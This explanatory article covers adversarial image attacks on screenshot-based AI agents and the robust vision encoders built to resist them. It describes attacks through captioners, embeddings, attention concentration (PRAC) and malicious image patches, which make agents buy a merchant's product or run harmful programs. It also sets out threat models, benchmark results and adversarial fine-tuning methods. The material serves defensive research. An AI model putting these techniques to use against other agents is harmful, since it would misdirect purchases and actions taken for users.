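# Adversarially robust vision encoders in agents that read screenshots

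## What does a screenshot agent see, and what can an attacker change?

A screenshot agent is an AI system that operates a computer by looking at pictures of the screen. A person gives it a task in words, and software sends it a screenshot. The agent responds with a click or keystrokes, then receives the next screenshot. Inside the agent, a neural network called a vision encoder turns each screenshot into vectors (lists of numbers), which a language model reads together with the task. Researchers have known since about 2013 that small, deliberate changes to an image's pixels can make neural networks misread it badly. An image altered this way is called an adversarial image, and it can cause an agent that is able to spend money to make a purchase. One proposed remedy is a robust encoder, which is a vision encoder trained so that small pixel changes alter its output only slightly.

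Some current agents depend entirely on the screenshot. The agent in *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, 2026) receives no page code or list of buttons, acts only through mouse and keyboard, and scores 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer tasks. Two developer guides, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* and OpenAI's *Computer use*, describe the same loop for commercial models, in which the model returns clicks and typing and the developer's software carries them out.

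### One step of a shopping agent

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) contains 910 web tasks on self-hosted shopping, classifieds and forum sites. In one task, the agent must buy the cheapest red blanket in a shop's blankets and throws category. The listing page gives prices as text, but a blanket's colour may show only in its photo, so the agent needs the pictures.

The step begins with a screenshot, which at 1,920 by 1,080 holds about two million pixels, each with red, green and blue values between 0 and 255. Software then resizes the image to suit the encoder, so the pixels the encoder receives often differ slightly from those on the page. *CutVerse* (2026) describes rounding the sides to multiples of 32 pixels for Qwen3-VL, an open-weight vision-language model (a language model joined to a vision encoder). For the older Qwen2.5-VL, the multiple is 28, according to *GUI-Perturbed*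 (2026). Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* recommends that developers shrink large screenshots before sending them, because the service limits image size and clicks miss their targets when the scaling is wrong.

The encoder cuts the image into square patches and produces a vector for each. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, is simple enough to follow in detail. Its software crops the image to a square and divides it into 576 patches, as *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) sets out. The 576 vectors that come out of the encoder have the wrong length for the language model, so a small component, the projector, converts them. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA, the projector is a single matrix W:

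H = W · Z

Here Z denotes the encoder's vectors and H denotes the visual tokens, each the same length as the language model's word vectors. The visual tokens come before the instruction, and the language model generates its answer from the combined sequence, one token at a time.

LLaVA's encoder is a pretrained CLIP model. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, training updates the projector, and later part of the language model, but leaves the encoder's weights fixed. As a result, any errors CLIP makes on an altered image pass directly to the language model. An engineer can also, in principle, swap in a more robust encoder without rebuilding the rest, provided the new vectors mean roughly what the old ones meant.

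The model's answer is only text. In the prompts that the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) prints for its screen-clicking tests, the model must return a small structured record containing an action, such as a left click, and a pair of coordinates. A parser then extracts the action and coordinates. Qwen3-VL can express positions on a grid from 0 to 999, and *CutVerse* converts a horizontal position to pixels by multiplying it by the screen width, dividing by 999 and rounding down. A horizontal position of 412 on a screen 1,920 pixels wide becomes pixel 791. The software clicks there, the blanket's page opens, and the loop starts again.

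### Agents that get more than the picture

Many web agents also receive text about the page. Koh and colleagues list the options they tried or inherited: the page's raw HTML; the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page made for assistive software; the plain screenshot; and a screenshot on which a script has drawn a numbered box around everything clickable. With a tree or numbered boxes, the agent names an element ("click 21") instead of giving coordinates. The two big commercial suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic, now offer separate tools for these approaches. OpenAI has one toolset for screenshots with mouse and keyboard and another that reads the page's text and controls. Anthropic likewise points developers to a browser tool for work that stays inside web pages.

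Koh and colleagues also ran a small captioning model over every image on the page and added its descriptions to the element list. This raised task success from 7.25% to 12.75% for GPT-4 without any screenshot; GPT-4V, which also had the screenshot, reached 15.05%. These figures date from early 2024 and are a poor guide to what agents manage today, but the improvement explains why captions became popular. Because the captions are generated from an image's pixels, a seller who can fool the captioner can write into the agent's text input.

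### CLIP and embeddings

An embedding is the vector, or set of vectors, that an encoder produces for an input. CLIP is a family of paired encoders, one for images and one for text, whose embeddings share the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N matching image-text pairs, increases the similarity between the embeddings in each pair, and decreases it for the N² − N mismatched pairs. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so the model had to distinguish each image's caption from 32,767 wrong ones.

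The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the caption "a red blanket" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), the caption "a blue towel" has (0.8, −0.6), and a photo of a blue towel has (0.96, −0.28). These vectors all have length 1, so the cosine of any two is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The photo's cosine is 0.768 + 0.168 = 0.936 with "a blue towel" and 0.576 − 0.224 = 0.352 with "a red blanket", so the encoder correctly matches the photo to "a blue towel".

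Now the towel's seller alters the photo's pixels so that its embedding moves to (0.8, 0.6), though a shopper still sees a blue towel. The embedding's similarity to "a red blanket" is 0.96, and its similarity to "a blue towel" is 0.28. A robust encoder would keep the altered photo's embedding close to (0.96, −0.28).

The example is simplified in that CLIP's training compares a single summary vector per image, whereas LLaVA's language model receives a separate vector for each patch. The summary and patch vectors are related but different, and an encoder might keep one more stable than the other.

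### What the attacker controls

In the usual threat model, the attacker is a platform user with limited control, such as a merchant who can upload a picture of their own product. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) studies shopping agents that must respect a price condition, and gives the merchant full control of that one image but none over the platform's code or competitors' images. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) also assumes the attacker cannot change the agent's software or the user's request. The picture is a small part of what the agent receives. For example, a 200 by 200 pixel thumbnail covers about 2% of a 1,920 by 1,080 screen.

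Under these limits, the merchant has to prepare the image without knowing what the shopper will ask for, which products will appear next to theirs or where on the page the image will appear. Qian and Kang instead assume the attacker knows the evaluation screenshot or a stable page layout, which they acknowledge is more than a merchant gets by uploading a photo. Other work assumes the attacker controls the entire rendered page. Because these attackers differ so much in what they know and control, their success rates shouldn't be ranked together.

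A seller who alters only a photo leaves the page's text unchanged. A towel's $500 price still appears on the screen and in any element list, so the attack has to succeed despite that evidence. In Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, the attacker instead inserts code into the page, so that the same fake error message appears in both the screenshot and the accessibility tree.

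That fake message is a readable injection, meaning misleading text, icons or pop-ups that a person could also see and read. Another example is a "Best Deal" banner laid over a product photo. Readable injections and small pixel changes may both arrive inside an image, but altered pixels make the encoder produce vectors that do not fit what a person would see, while a readable injection may be encoded correctly and still mislead the agent. Published security scores often concern readable injections. For example, the Qwen Team and Xlang Lab report that attack success fell from 36.6% for an earlier model to 16.4% on RedTeamCUA, a benchmark of adversarial on-screen content, but this is not evidence of robustness to altered pixels.

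### How small is a small change?

Researchers fix the size of a pixel change with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). It is the largest amount by which any single channel value may move, as a fraction of 255. If δ is the change to the whole image, the condition is

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where the bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest entry in δ, ignoring its sign. At 8/255, a channel value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Values can't leave the range from 0 to 255, so a 3 may become anything from 0 to 11.

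| Budget | Share of the full range | What a value of 120 may become |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 116 to 124 |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 112 to 128 |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 104 to 136 |

The budget limits how much each value can change, but not how many values can change. A photo of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 channel values, and the attacker can change all of them, choosing whether to raise or lower each one. Qian and Kang tested an agent called Mobile-Agent-v2 on 200 scenarios in which the attacker wanted it to choose an expensive item over a cheap one. The agent chose the expensive item in 4% of scenarios with clean pictures and in 7% with random noise at 8/255. Random noise of that size has little effect, so the attack depends on choosing the direction of each change.

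The budget is also only a rough measure of visibility. The same change of 16/255 may be invisible in a woollen texture but faintly visible on a plain white background.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker normally needs a model to optimise against when choosing those directions. In a white-box attack, that model is the target itself, and the attacker uses its weights to calculate how each pixel affects the answer. This is realistic for open-weight models, which anyone can download. For a closed commercial model, the attacker has to use a transfer attack, preparing the image on another model (the surrogate) and using it unchanged on the target.

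White-box and black-box access can overlap. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah et al., 2024) used four public CLIP encoders as surrogates for closed models. If the target were a model like LLaVA, which contains a frozen public CLIP encoder, one of those surrogates could be the target's own encoder. The attacker would then lack only the weights of the projector and the language model.

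An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. A defence tested only with non-adaptive attacks can look much better than it is. When Wu and colleagues gave an agent a second model that checked its work, attack success fell from 31% to 25%, but when the attack also targeted the checker, success rose to 36%, higher than with no checker. Similarly, an image prepared against ordinary CLIP may fail on a robust encoder only because the attacker targeted a different network, so a robust encoder needs to be tested with an attack optimised against it.

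### Two measures, and where to take them

Attack success rate is the share of attacked trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If the merchant's item ends up in the basket in 50 of 200 trials, the rate is 25%. Evaluations should also report the rate without an attack, since agents sometimes pick the wrong item unprompted, as the 4% above shows. Clean accuracy is performance on the ordinary task without an attack. Evaluating a defence requires both attack success rate and clean accuracy, because an agent that refuses every purchase is useless even though its attack success rate is zero.

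An attacked agent can fail at the user's task without doing what the attacker wants. When Liu and colleagues showed an agent screenshots with fake page elements, it completed 15.6% of its simple web tasks safely, down from 36.9% without an attack, and leaked the user's private data in 34.4%. In the remaining half of the runs, it neither completed the task safely nor leaked the data.

The choice of trials also affects the results. Han and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without an attack, so clean accuracy is 100% by construction. Wu and colleagues started each run at the page with the altered picture, which guarantees that the agent meets it. Both choices make sense for isolating the effect of the image, but the results don't show how likely a real shopper is to lose money, since many shoppers would never open that page.

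An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the classifier outputs the wrong label, and an attack on a question-answering model succeeds when the model gives the wrong answer. With an agent, the language model may also weigh the altered image against other evidence, and its answer must then pass through the parser and the browser. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, 92% of the captions carried the attacker's text, but only 31% of the attacks reached their goal. Attacks can also fail because page elements are numbered. An altered photo might reliably make the model answer "click 21" because the merchant's product had that number when the attacker prepared the image. If the shop then reorders its listing, the agent clicks on a different product. When Han and colleagues rescored two earlier image attacks by the click that the browser actually executed, neither averaged above 17.4%. They caution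 against reading this as proof that agents are robust, and their own attack, which was designed with the final click in mind, did far better.

Qian and Kang's tests on closed models end when the model, given one screenshot, names one position. No browser carries out a purchase, so the results measure only wrong choices of coordinates.

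## How do small pixel changes misdirect these agents?

Random noise at 8/255 barely affected Mobile-Agent-v2 in Qian and Kang's test, yet a chosen change of the same size can determine what an agent buys. Most of the difference comes from how the effects of many small changes add up. A 300 by 300 photo has 270,000 channel values. If moving any one of them by the full 8/255 shifts some score inside the network by 0.0001, an attacker who picks the helpful direction for every value can shift the score by 27. With random directions, most of the shifts cancel out, and the total is typically about 0.05 (0.0001 times the square root of 270,000). Real networks aren't this linear, but over such small changes they are often close enough for the attack to work.

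The attacker first chooses an objective, a score that rises as the agent gets closer to the wrong action. The attacker can base it on the image's embedding, an intermediate caption or the agent's final output. The attacker then uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel value rises, to find which way to change each pixel.

### Three targets

In what follows, x is the original photo and δ is the change, which always stays within the budget ε. The towel seller in the earlier example aimed at the embedding. If E is the image encoder and t is the embedding of whatever the photo should resemble, the objective is

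maximise cos(E(x + δ), t)

The attacker needs only the encoder to prepare such an image. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, used a version that measures squared distance instead of the cosine. They point out that the encoder of a small Qwen2.5-VL model has 670 million of the model's 3.7 billion parameters, so the calculation takes little compute. The attacker also doesn't need to know the shopper's request. But the altered embedding still has to pass through the projector, the language model and the parser, none of which the attacker optimised against. The model might describe the towel as a red blanket and still click on another product.

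Where an agent relies on a captioning model, the attacker can choose a text z and make the captioner produce it:

maximise log p_caption(z | x + δ)

p_caption is the probability the captioner assigns to the text. The calculation uses the captioner's own encoder and text generator, and the result enters the agent's prompt as words. This attack bypasses the agent's main vision encoder, so making that encoder robust would not prevent it.

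The third target is the agent's response itself, written y:

maximise log p_agent(y | task, screenshot containing x + δ)

This calculation covers every step from resizing the screenshot to generating the last token of the answer, leaving out only the parser and the browser. It is the most direct objective, but the attacker has to know the desired response in advance. That is awkward for a merchant, because the product's number and position on the page can change.

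### VWA-Adv

Wu and colleagues built VWA-Adv, the early benchmark for these attacks, on VisualWebArena. Each of its 200 tasks includes an ordinary user request, an attacker's goal, and a script that checks whether the agent fulfilled that goal. In some tasks, the attacker tries to misrepresent an item, for example by giving a used car a lower mileage. In others, the attacker tries to change what the agent does, such as making it add the attacker's item to the cart or leave a comment. In the image attacks, the attacker alters one picture that fills less than 5% of the page, changing each pixel value by at most 16/256 of its full range.

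The highest success rate, 67%, came from an attack on the captioner of an agent built on GPT-4V. The same attack succeeded 31% of the time with GPT-4o. These figures are from the paper's latest version and differ from those in earlier versions. Newer models have since replaced both, so the rates are out of date, but the mechanism still matters wherever an agent relies on an open-weight captioner. The attack could make the captioner output sentences that no normal caption would contain, such as a claim that the item is the cheapest on the page, whatever its label says.

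For agents without such a captioner, Wu and colleagues used an embedding attack. It alters the photo to increase its similarity to a description the attacker chose and reduce its similarity to a description of its actual contents, summed over four surrogate CLIP encoders. When GPT-4o captioned each picture itself, 38% of the captions contained the attacker's content and 19% of the attacks succeeded. When GPT-4o received only the screenshot, without captions, the success rate fell to 10%.

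Part of the reason is that a product photo is small on a full page. Wu and colleagues tested this by placing four images on a blank background and asking the model to pick the one that matched the attacker's description. With an image 128 pixels wide, the attack worked 29% of the time in a screenshot of 2,048 pixels and 45% of the time in one of 512 pixels. Adding text that described the original image reduced these rates to 13% and 22%. A truthful product title therefore gives some protection, and pages with large pictures and little text, as in many phone apps, are probably easier to attack.

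Wu and colleagues also studied what happens when developers add components to an agent. They treat the agent as a graph and estimate, for each link, how often the information passing along it would lead to the attacker's goal if every later component acted on it. For example, if 80% of captions carry the attack and the main model acts on half of those, 40% of its actions serve the attacker's goal. Another component can reduce that share further, but if it also processes the altered image, it gives the attacker another way to influence the agent.

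The second model that checked the agent's work could lower or raise the attacker's success rate, as the earlier figures showed. So could a value function, a model that scores several proposed actions so that the agent can take the best one. Adding a clean value function lowered the attacker's success rate from 31% to 26%, while adding an attacked one raised it to 38%. Even when the main model received only clean input, attacking only the checker or only the value function gave the attacker an 8% success rate.

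In these experiments the attack came through captions, but the lesson should also apply to encoders. If a developer gives the main model a robust encoder but leaves an ordinary one in the checker, an attacker can target the checker.

### Pulling attention towards one product

More recent work gets around the merchant's problem of not knowing which click to ask for. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, aim at the language model's attention. As a language model generates each token, it assigns weights to the tokens before it, including the visual tokens, and these weights determine how much each of them contributes. The attack, called PRAC, increases the share of this weight that falls on the merchant's picture:

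maximise the average of log( A(product picture) / A(whole screenshot) )

A is the attention that the model's answer tokens give to a region, and the average is taken over those tokens and many parts of the network. This objective is computed between the embedding and the final output. It depends on the encoder, the projector and the language model's layers, but it doesn't specify a click, so it stays the same wherever the product appears on the page. Chameleon, an earlier attack, used a related idea by adding an attention term to an output objective.

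Seip and Hein tested PRAC in a mock shop that shows five products of one fashion category in a row. The attacker can alter one product picture, which covers 6.7% of the page, within a budget of 8/255. They have full access to the model but can't choose the picture's position or the competing products. Across 40 altered product pictures, four open-weight models and several agent prompts, the models chose the attacker's product 83.7% of the time, compared with 20.7% for clean pictures. An attack on the final output, strengthened with the same optimisation improvements, reached 61.1%. The table gives the rates for the prompt used when preparing the images.

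| Model | Clean picture | Output attack | PRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.5% | 60.2% | 93.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 21.9% | 62.4% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.2% | 78.7% | 97.7% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 21.6% | 59.4% | 75.4% |

The CLIP attack from VWA-Adv did no better here than a clean picture, at 19.7%. Writing "Choose this product" visibly on the photo gave 35.5%, less than half the rate of the hidden change.

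Seip and Hein also checked whether attention shifts as intended. On clean pages, they ranked the five products by the attention their pictures received. The product a model chose had an average rank between 1.43 and 2.19, depending on the model, compared with an expected 3 if choices were unrelated to attention. So attention predicts the choice fairly well even without an attack. Altering a picture raised its share of the attention on the screenshot from 6.4% to 21.2% on average. Kimi-VL's clean choices followed attention most closely, and it was also the easiest model to redirect. EvoCUA's followed attention least closely, and it was the hardest to redirect, but four models are too few to draw firm conclusions from this pattern.

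The 83.7% came from a shop that displayed no prices and where every product was a valid answer to the request. The attack only had to sway a choice between acceptable items, not make an agent buy a towel when the user had asked for a blanket. A second test used a booking site with eight listings that included prices and ratings. There the agents chose the attacker's listing 50.5% of the time, against 11.2% without an attack, but the rate ranged from 25.5% on GLM-4.6V to 89.4% on Qwen3-VL. The listings were also smaller than the shop's products and had more possible positions, so the lower average can't be attributed to the prices and ratings alone.

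Halving the attack's pixel-change budget to 4/255 on Qwen3-VL cut its success rate from between 86% and 99% to between 36% and 64%, depending on the prompt, on a subset of 12 products. Seip and Hein did not retune the attack for the smaller budget, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. Ordinary JPEG compression, which a shop may apply to the photos that merchants upload, reduced success to between 19% and 28% across the four models. When the researchers accounted for compression in preparing the images, average success recovered to 41.3%.

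PRAC is a serious problem for agents built on known open weights, but there is little sign yet that it threatens agents built on closed models. Many companies build agents by further training an open-weight model. On three of four such derivatives, images made for the original model succeeded at a rate within three percentage points of the rate on the original. On the fourth, Cosmos-Reason2, success fell to 57.8% or 35.0%, depending on the prompt. Images made against three open models at once had almost no effect on two small commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano.

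### Malicious image patches

An attack on an agent's final output works best when the target output doesn't depend on where the picture is. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that operate a Windows computer by writing short programs that software then executes, in *MIP against Agent*. The text of a harmful program is the same wherever the picture appears. The researchers chose two such programs, one that fills the computer's memory and one that opens a pornographic website, and made the agent generate the entire program after seeing an altered image. They counted an attack as successful only if the output matched the target exactly.

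The researchers placed these malicious image patches (MIPs) in a desktop wallpaper or social media post, where they took up about one-seventh of the screenshot. The limit on changes to each pixel was 25/255, about three times PRAC's, but in the wallpaper the researchers faded the change towards the edges to make it harder to see. Most of the tests used Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open-weight model, in the Windows Agent Arena test environment.

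A patch prepared for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair. It often worked with other requests, but never on another screenshot, even one that differed only in the desktop icons or in the other posts on the page. The researchers then prepared patches against 12 requests and 12 screenshots together. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, these patches succeeded every time on new requests and new screenshots. At temperature 1, where the model samples more freely, they succeeded between 75% and 90% of the time.

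Aichberger and colleagues then changed other parts of the agent. Like many such agents, theirs used a screen parser, a program that draws numbered boxes on the screenshot and lists the elements in text. With a parser the attack had not been prepared for, it succeeded between 40% and 98% of the time at temperature 0. In another test, the agent had to open a browser and find the social media site before it reached the patch, so its prompt already contained a record of earlier steps. On new screenshots in this test, the two patches succeeded 67% and 42% of the time at temperature 0.

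Changing the model made the biggest difference to whether an attack worked. One patch prepared against three Llama 3.2 Vision models hijacked each of them in more than nine out of ten attempts, but it failed every time on a fourth model from the same series. PRAC's images usually still worked after the model was trained further. A plausible reason is that the patch has to make the model produce a 33-token program without error, while PRAC only has to make it choose a particular product out of five.

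All of these tests favored the attacker by keeping the patch fully visible and, on the social media page, always placing it in the first post. The rates therefore don't show how often an agent would come across the patch.

### Is Qwen2.5-VL sturdier, or were the attacks too weak?

One comparison seems to go against the earlier results, which suggest that open-weight models are easy to misdirect. In *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, Paredes La Torre (2026) built a small online shop and let two agents buy products from screenshots, one based on LLaVA-v1.5-7B and the other on the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The perturbation budget was 16/255, with 630 trials for each attack on each model. Two of the attacks, BIM and PGD, are white-box and differ mainly in that BIM starts from the original photo and PGD from a randomly changed copy. The third is a transfer attack that uses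 four CLIP encoders as surrogates and pushes the photo's embedding away from its original position.

Paredes La Torre defines an attack as successful when the agent buys the attacker's product, but every reported success rate equals 100% minus the rate of correct purchases. The figures therefore include mistakes the agents make even without an attack. LLaVA bought the right product in 90.2% of clean trials and Qwen2.5-VL in 98.3%. The drop in correct purchases from those baselines measures the attacks' effect more fairly.

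| Attack | LLaVA: reported success | LLaVA: drop in correct purchases | Qwen2.5-VL: reported success | Qwen2.5-VL: drop in correct purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 52.6% | 42.8 points | 6.5% | 4.8 points |
| PGD | 53.8% | 44.0 points | 7.7% | 6.0 points |
| CLIP transfer | 66.9% | 57.1 points | 15.5% | 13.8 points |

The gap between the models is large either way. Paredes La Torre attributes it to differences in their architecture, but there are good reasons to doubt that this fully explains it.

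The transfer attack beat both white-box attacks on both models. An attacker who has the target's weights should be able to do at least as well as one who doesn't, since they could also run the transfer attack. The white-box attacks therefore most likely had a poor objective or poor optimisation, and in that case their results are weak evidence of the target's robustness. The transfer attack also suited LLaVA better, because LLaVA's encoder is itself a CLIP model. Qwen2.5-VL has a different encoder, so some of its apparent robustness may only reflect how much it differs from the surrogates.

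An experiment that did not involve agents suggests that Qwen2.5-VL's encoder is easy to disturb but hard to steer toward a chosen output. Zini and colleagues attacked the embeddings of the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B directly, asked the model to describe each altered image in one sentence, and had a separate language model judge the descriptions. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the description no longer matched the original image in 93.7% of cases. When they tried to make the model describe a particular other image, they succeeded only 9.2% of the time, rising to 25.0% with four times the budget.

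That distinction matters for a shop, since a merchant gains nothing if the agent merely stops recognising the product. Still, Zini and colleagues' test doesn't transfer directly to agents. They altered the entire image, whereas a merchant controls only a small part of the screenshot. They also paired images at random, so an attack might have to make a dog in a meadow pass for a bedside lamp, which should be harder than making a blue towel pass for a red blanket.

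Results for the next model in the family also suggest that Qwen models are not naturally robust. On Qwen3-VL, Seip and Hein's output attack succeeded only 32.5% of the time with prompts that asked for an action and no written reasoning, while PRAC succeeded 80.8% of the time with the same budget. Testing only the output attack would have made Qwen3-VL look much safer than it is. PRAC also succeeded 66.6% of the time on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, even though only a quarter of that model's layers use the kind of attention PRAC targets.

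Qwen2.5-VL may well be harder to steer than LLaVA. The evidence above does not rule this out, and the targeted results of Zini and colleagues give it some support. Settling the question would require testing both models in the same shop with a stronger white-box attack, such as PRAC. Wu and colleagues describe their own attacks' success rates as only a lower bound on the risk, and the 6.5% to 15.5% for Qwen2.5-VL is best read as a lower bound too.

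## How is a vision encoder trained to resist altered pixels?

Developers can make an encoder harder to attack through adversarial training. For each training image, software searches, as an attacker would, for the pixel changes that most disrupt the encoder's output, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce their effect. When developers start from an existing encoder such as CLIP, this is usually called adversarial fine-tuning. The result is called a robust encoder.

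*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) framed the task as two nested problems:

min_φ Σᵢ max_{‖z − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(φ, z)

Here φ is the network in training, xᵢ is the i-th training image, and z is any version of that image within the perturbation budget ε. L is the loss, a number that rises as the network's output gets worse. The inner max finds the z that gives the highest loss for each image under the current weights. The outer min then finds the weights that make the sum of these highest losses as low as possible.

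The inner problem covers every change within the budget, so solving it exactly would limit the damage from any attack of that size on the training images, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. For networks this large, researchers can only solve it approximately.

### One training step

In the earlier CLIP example, a photo of a blue towel had the embedding (0.96, −0.28). Suppose a training step uses that photo, and the loss is the squared distance between the altered photo's embedding and the original embedding.

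The software begins by searching for a damaging version of the photo. It calculates how the loss would change as each pixel value rises, moves every value slightly in the harmful direction, and pulls back any value that has left the budget. It repeats this several times (ten, in most of the work described below). The procedure is projected gradient descent, the same PGD that Paredes La Torre used as an attack. Say the altered photo's embedding ends up at (0.8, 0.6), close to "a red blanket". The loss is then

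(0.8 − 0.96)² + (0.6 + 0.28)² = 0.0256 + 0.7744 = 0.80

Next, the software keeps the altered photo fixed and calculates how the loss depends on the encoder's weights. It then changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Afterwards, the same altered photo might have the embedding (0.82, 0.55) and a loss of 0.71. In practice, the software does this for a batch of perhaps 64 or 128 photos and uses their average loss.

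The software then discards the altered photo. It has to search again the next time it reaches the original photo of the towel, because the weights have changed and different pixel changes are now the most harmful.

Alternating like this needs justification, because every change to the weights also changes which image is worst. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) cite Danskin's theorem. Roughly, it implies that if the search has found the true worst image, the software can ignore how that image would shift and still improve the weights in the right direction. Ten steps of PGD aren't guaranteed to find the true worst image, so the justification is only approximate. The strongest known attacks would get closer, but they are too slow to run on every training image. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that networks trained with the faster search have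 generally also resisted stronger attacks.

### TeCoA: keeping images matched to class names

Developers still have to choose the loss. The obvious choice for an ordinary image classifier is a loss that rises when the classifier gives the wrong label, but this badly damages CLIP. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for CLIP-like models, explains that standard adversarial training breaks the match between image and text embeddings, so CLIP loses its ability to recognise categories from their names alone.

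TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, keeps the text embeddings in the loss. It uses ImageNet, a large collection of photos labelled by class. For each class k, CLIP's text encoder ψ produces an embedding of a short text tₖ, such as "A photo of a towel". The score of class k for an image z is

fₖ(z) = cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))

and the training objective is

min_φ Σᵢ max_{‖z − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε} −log( e^{f_yᵢ(z)} / Σₖ e^{fₖ(z)} )

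where yᵢ is the correct class of photo xᵢ, and φ is now CLIP's image encoder. The fraction is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the cross-entropy loss. The text encoder doesn't change.

With only two classes, "a blue towel" and "a red blanket", the clean towel photo scores 0.936 for the towel and 0.352 for the blanket, which gives a loss of 0.44. The altered photo at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.28 and 0.96, which gives a loss of 1.09. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on the altered photo.

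Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identify two problems with using a TeCoA encoder inside a vision-language model. One is that the loss involves only ImageNet's class names, so it does not preserve the embeddings' relation to any other text. ImageNet has no class for much of what appears in a shop's listings.

The other problem is that the cosine ignores length. An encoder that outputs (1.92, −0.56) for the towel instead of (0.96, −0.28) has the same scores and loss. But the original LLaVA's projector is a single matrix, so doubling a vector doubles the resulting visual token, and the language model wasn't trained on tokens like that.

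TeCoA's results also depend on how thoroughly developers train it. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original version used a two-step search and a budget of just 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues got better results by retraining it with a ten-step search, and used that version in their comparisons.

### FARE: keeping the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), drops the class names and compares embeddings directly:

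min_φ Σᵢ max_{‖z − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖φ(z) − φ_original(xᵢ)‖²

φ is the new encoder, which starts as a copy of CLIP's. φ_original is the unmodified CLIP encoder, whose weights stay frozen throughout. xᵢ is a clean training image, z is an altered version of it within the budget ε, and the double bars with the square denote the squared distance between two vectors, as in the training step above. Training therefore brings the new encoder's output for the worst altered photo close to the old encoder's output for the clean photo.

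This method needs no labels such as "towel", because the original encoder's output for each photo serves as the correct answer. Any collection of images would work, and Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet only to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair.

The training also takes little compute. It goes through ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photos twice, and each time a photo needs about eleven rounds of calculation, ten for the search and one to update the weights. The total is about 28 million rounds, compared with 12.8 billion for CLIP's original training, which used 400 million images 32 times each. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that their training takes about 0.2% of the compute of the original.

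### Why the language model needs no retraining

The FARE objective has a useful side effect. An unaltered photo is itself within the budget, since a change of zero is allowed. The worst-case loss for a photo is therefore at least as large as its clean loss:

‖φ(x) − φ_original(x)‖² ≤ max_{‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖φ(z) − φ_original(x)‖²

If training reduces the right-hand side to 0.01, the new encoder's embedding of the clean photo is within 0.1 of the old encoder's. The projector and the language model then receive nearly the same input, so a developer can swap the encoder without changing anything else.

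Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that small distances preserve CLIP's matching of images to text. For any text t,

|cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ_original(x), ψ(t))| ≤ (2 / ‖φ_original(x)‖) · ‖φ(x) − φ_original(x)‖

The towel's original embedding has length 1, so a shift of 0.1 can change each cosine by at most 0.2. Its cosine with "a blue towel" stays above 0.73 and its cosine with "a red blanket" stays below 0.56, so the match can't flip. The same inequality holds when φ(z), the embedding of an altered photo, replaces φ(x). If 0.01 really were the worst-case loss, no change within the budget could make the photo match "a red blanket" better than "a blue towel".

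In practice, this training doesn't guarantee that the encoder will resist every altered image, because a longer search may find a worse image than the one PGD found. Training also never reduces the loss to zero, so embeddings of clean images shift a little and the model loses some accuracy on them.

Schlarmann and colleagues define φ(x) as a point in the space that CLIP shares between images and text, so the loss covers the summary vector for the whole image, while LLaVA's language model reads the patch vectors. Neither the objective nor the proof requires the patch vectors to stay stable, so experiments are needed to show whether swapping the robust encoder into LLaVA works.

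### The 2024 tests on LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues put their encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B and kept its projector and language model fixed. They then altered images to try to make the model output an exact text chosen by the attacker. They tried each of six target texts on 25 images. The targets included "Sell your stocks", a link to a website and a line of code for sending an email. The attacks were white-box attacks on the whole model, including whichever encoder it contained. The researchers ran them for a long time because shorter attacks succeeded much less often.

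| Encoder in LLaVA | Budget used in training | Attack success at 2/255 | Attack success at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 100% | 100% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 0% | 3.3% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 0% | 2.0% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 0% | 0% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 0% | 0% |

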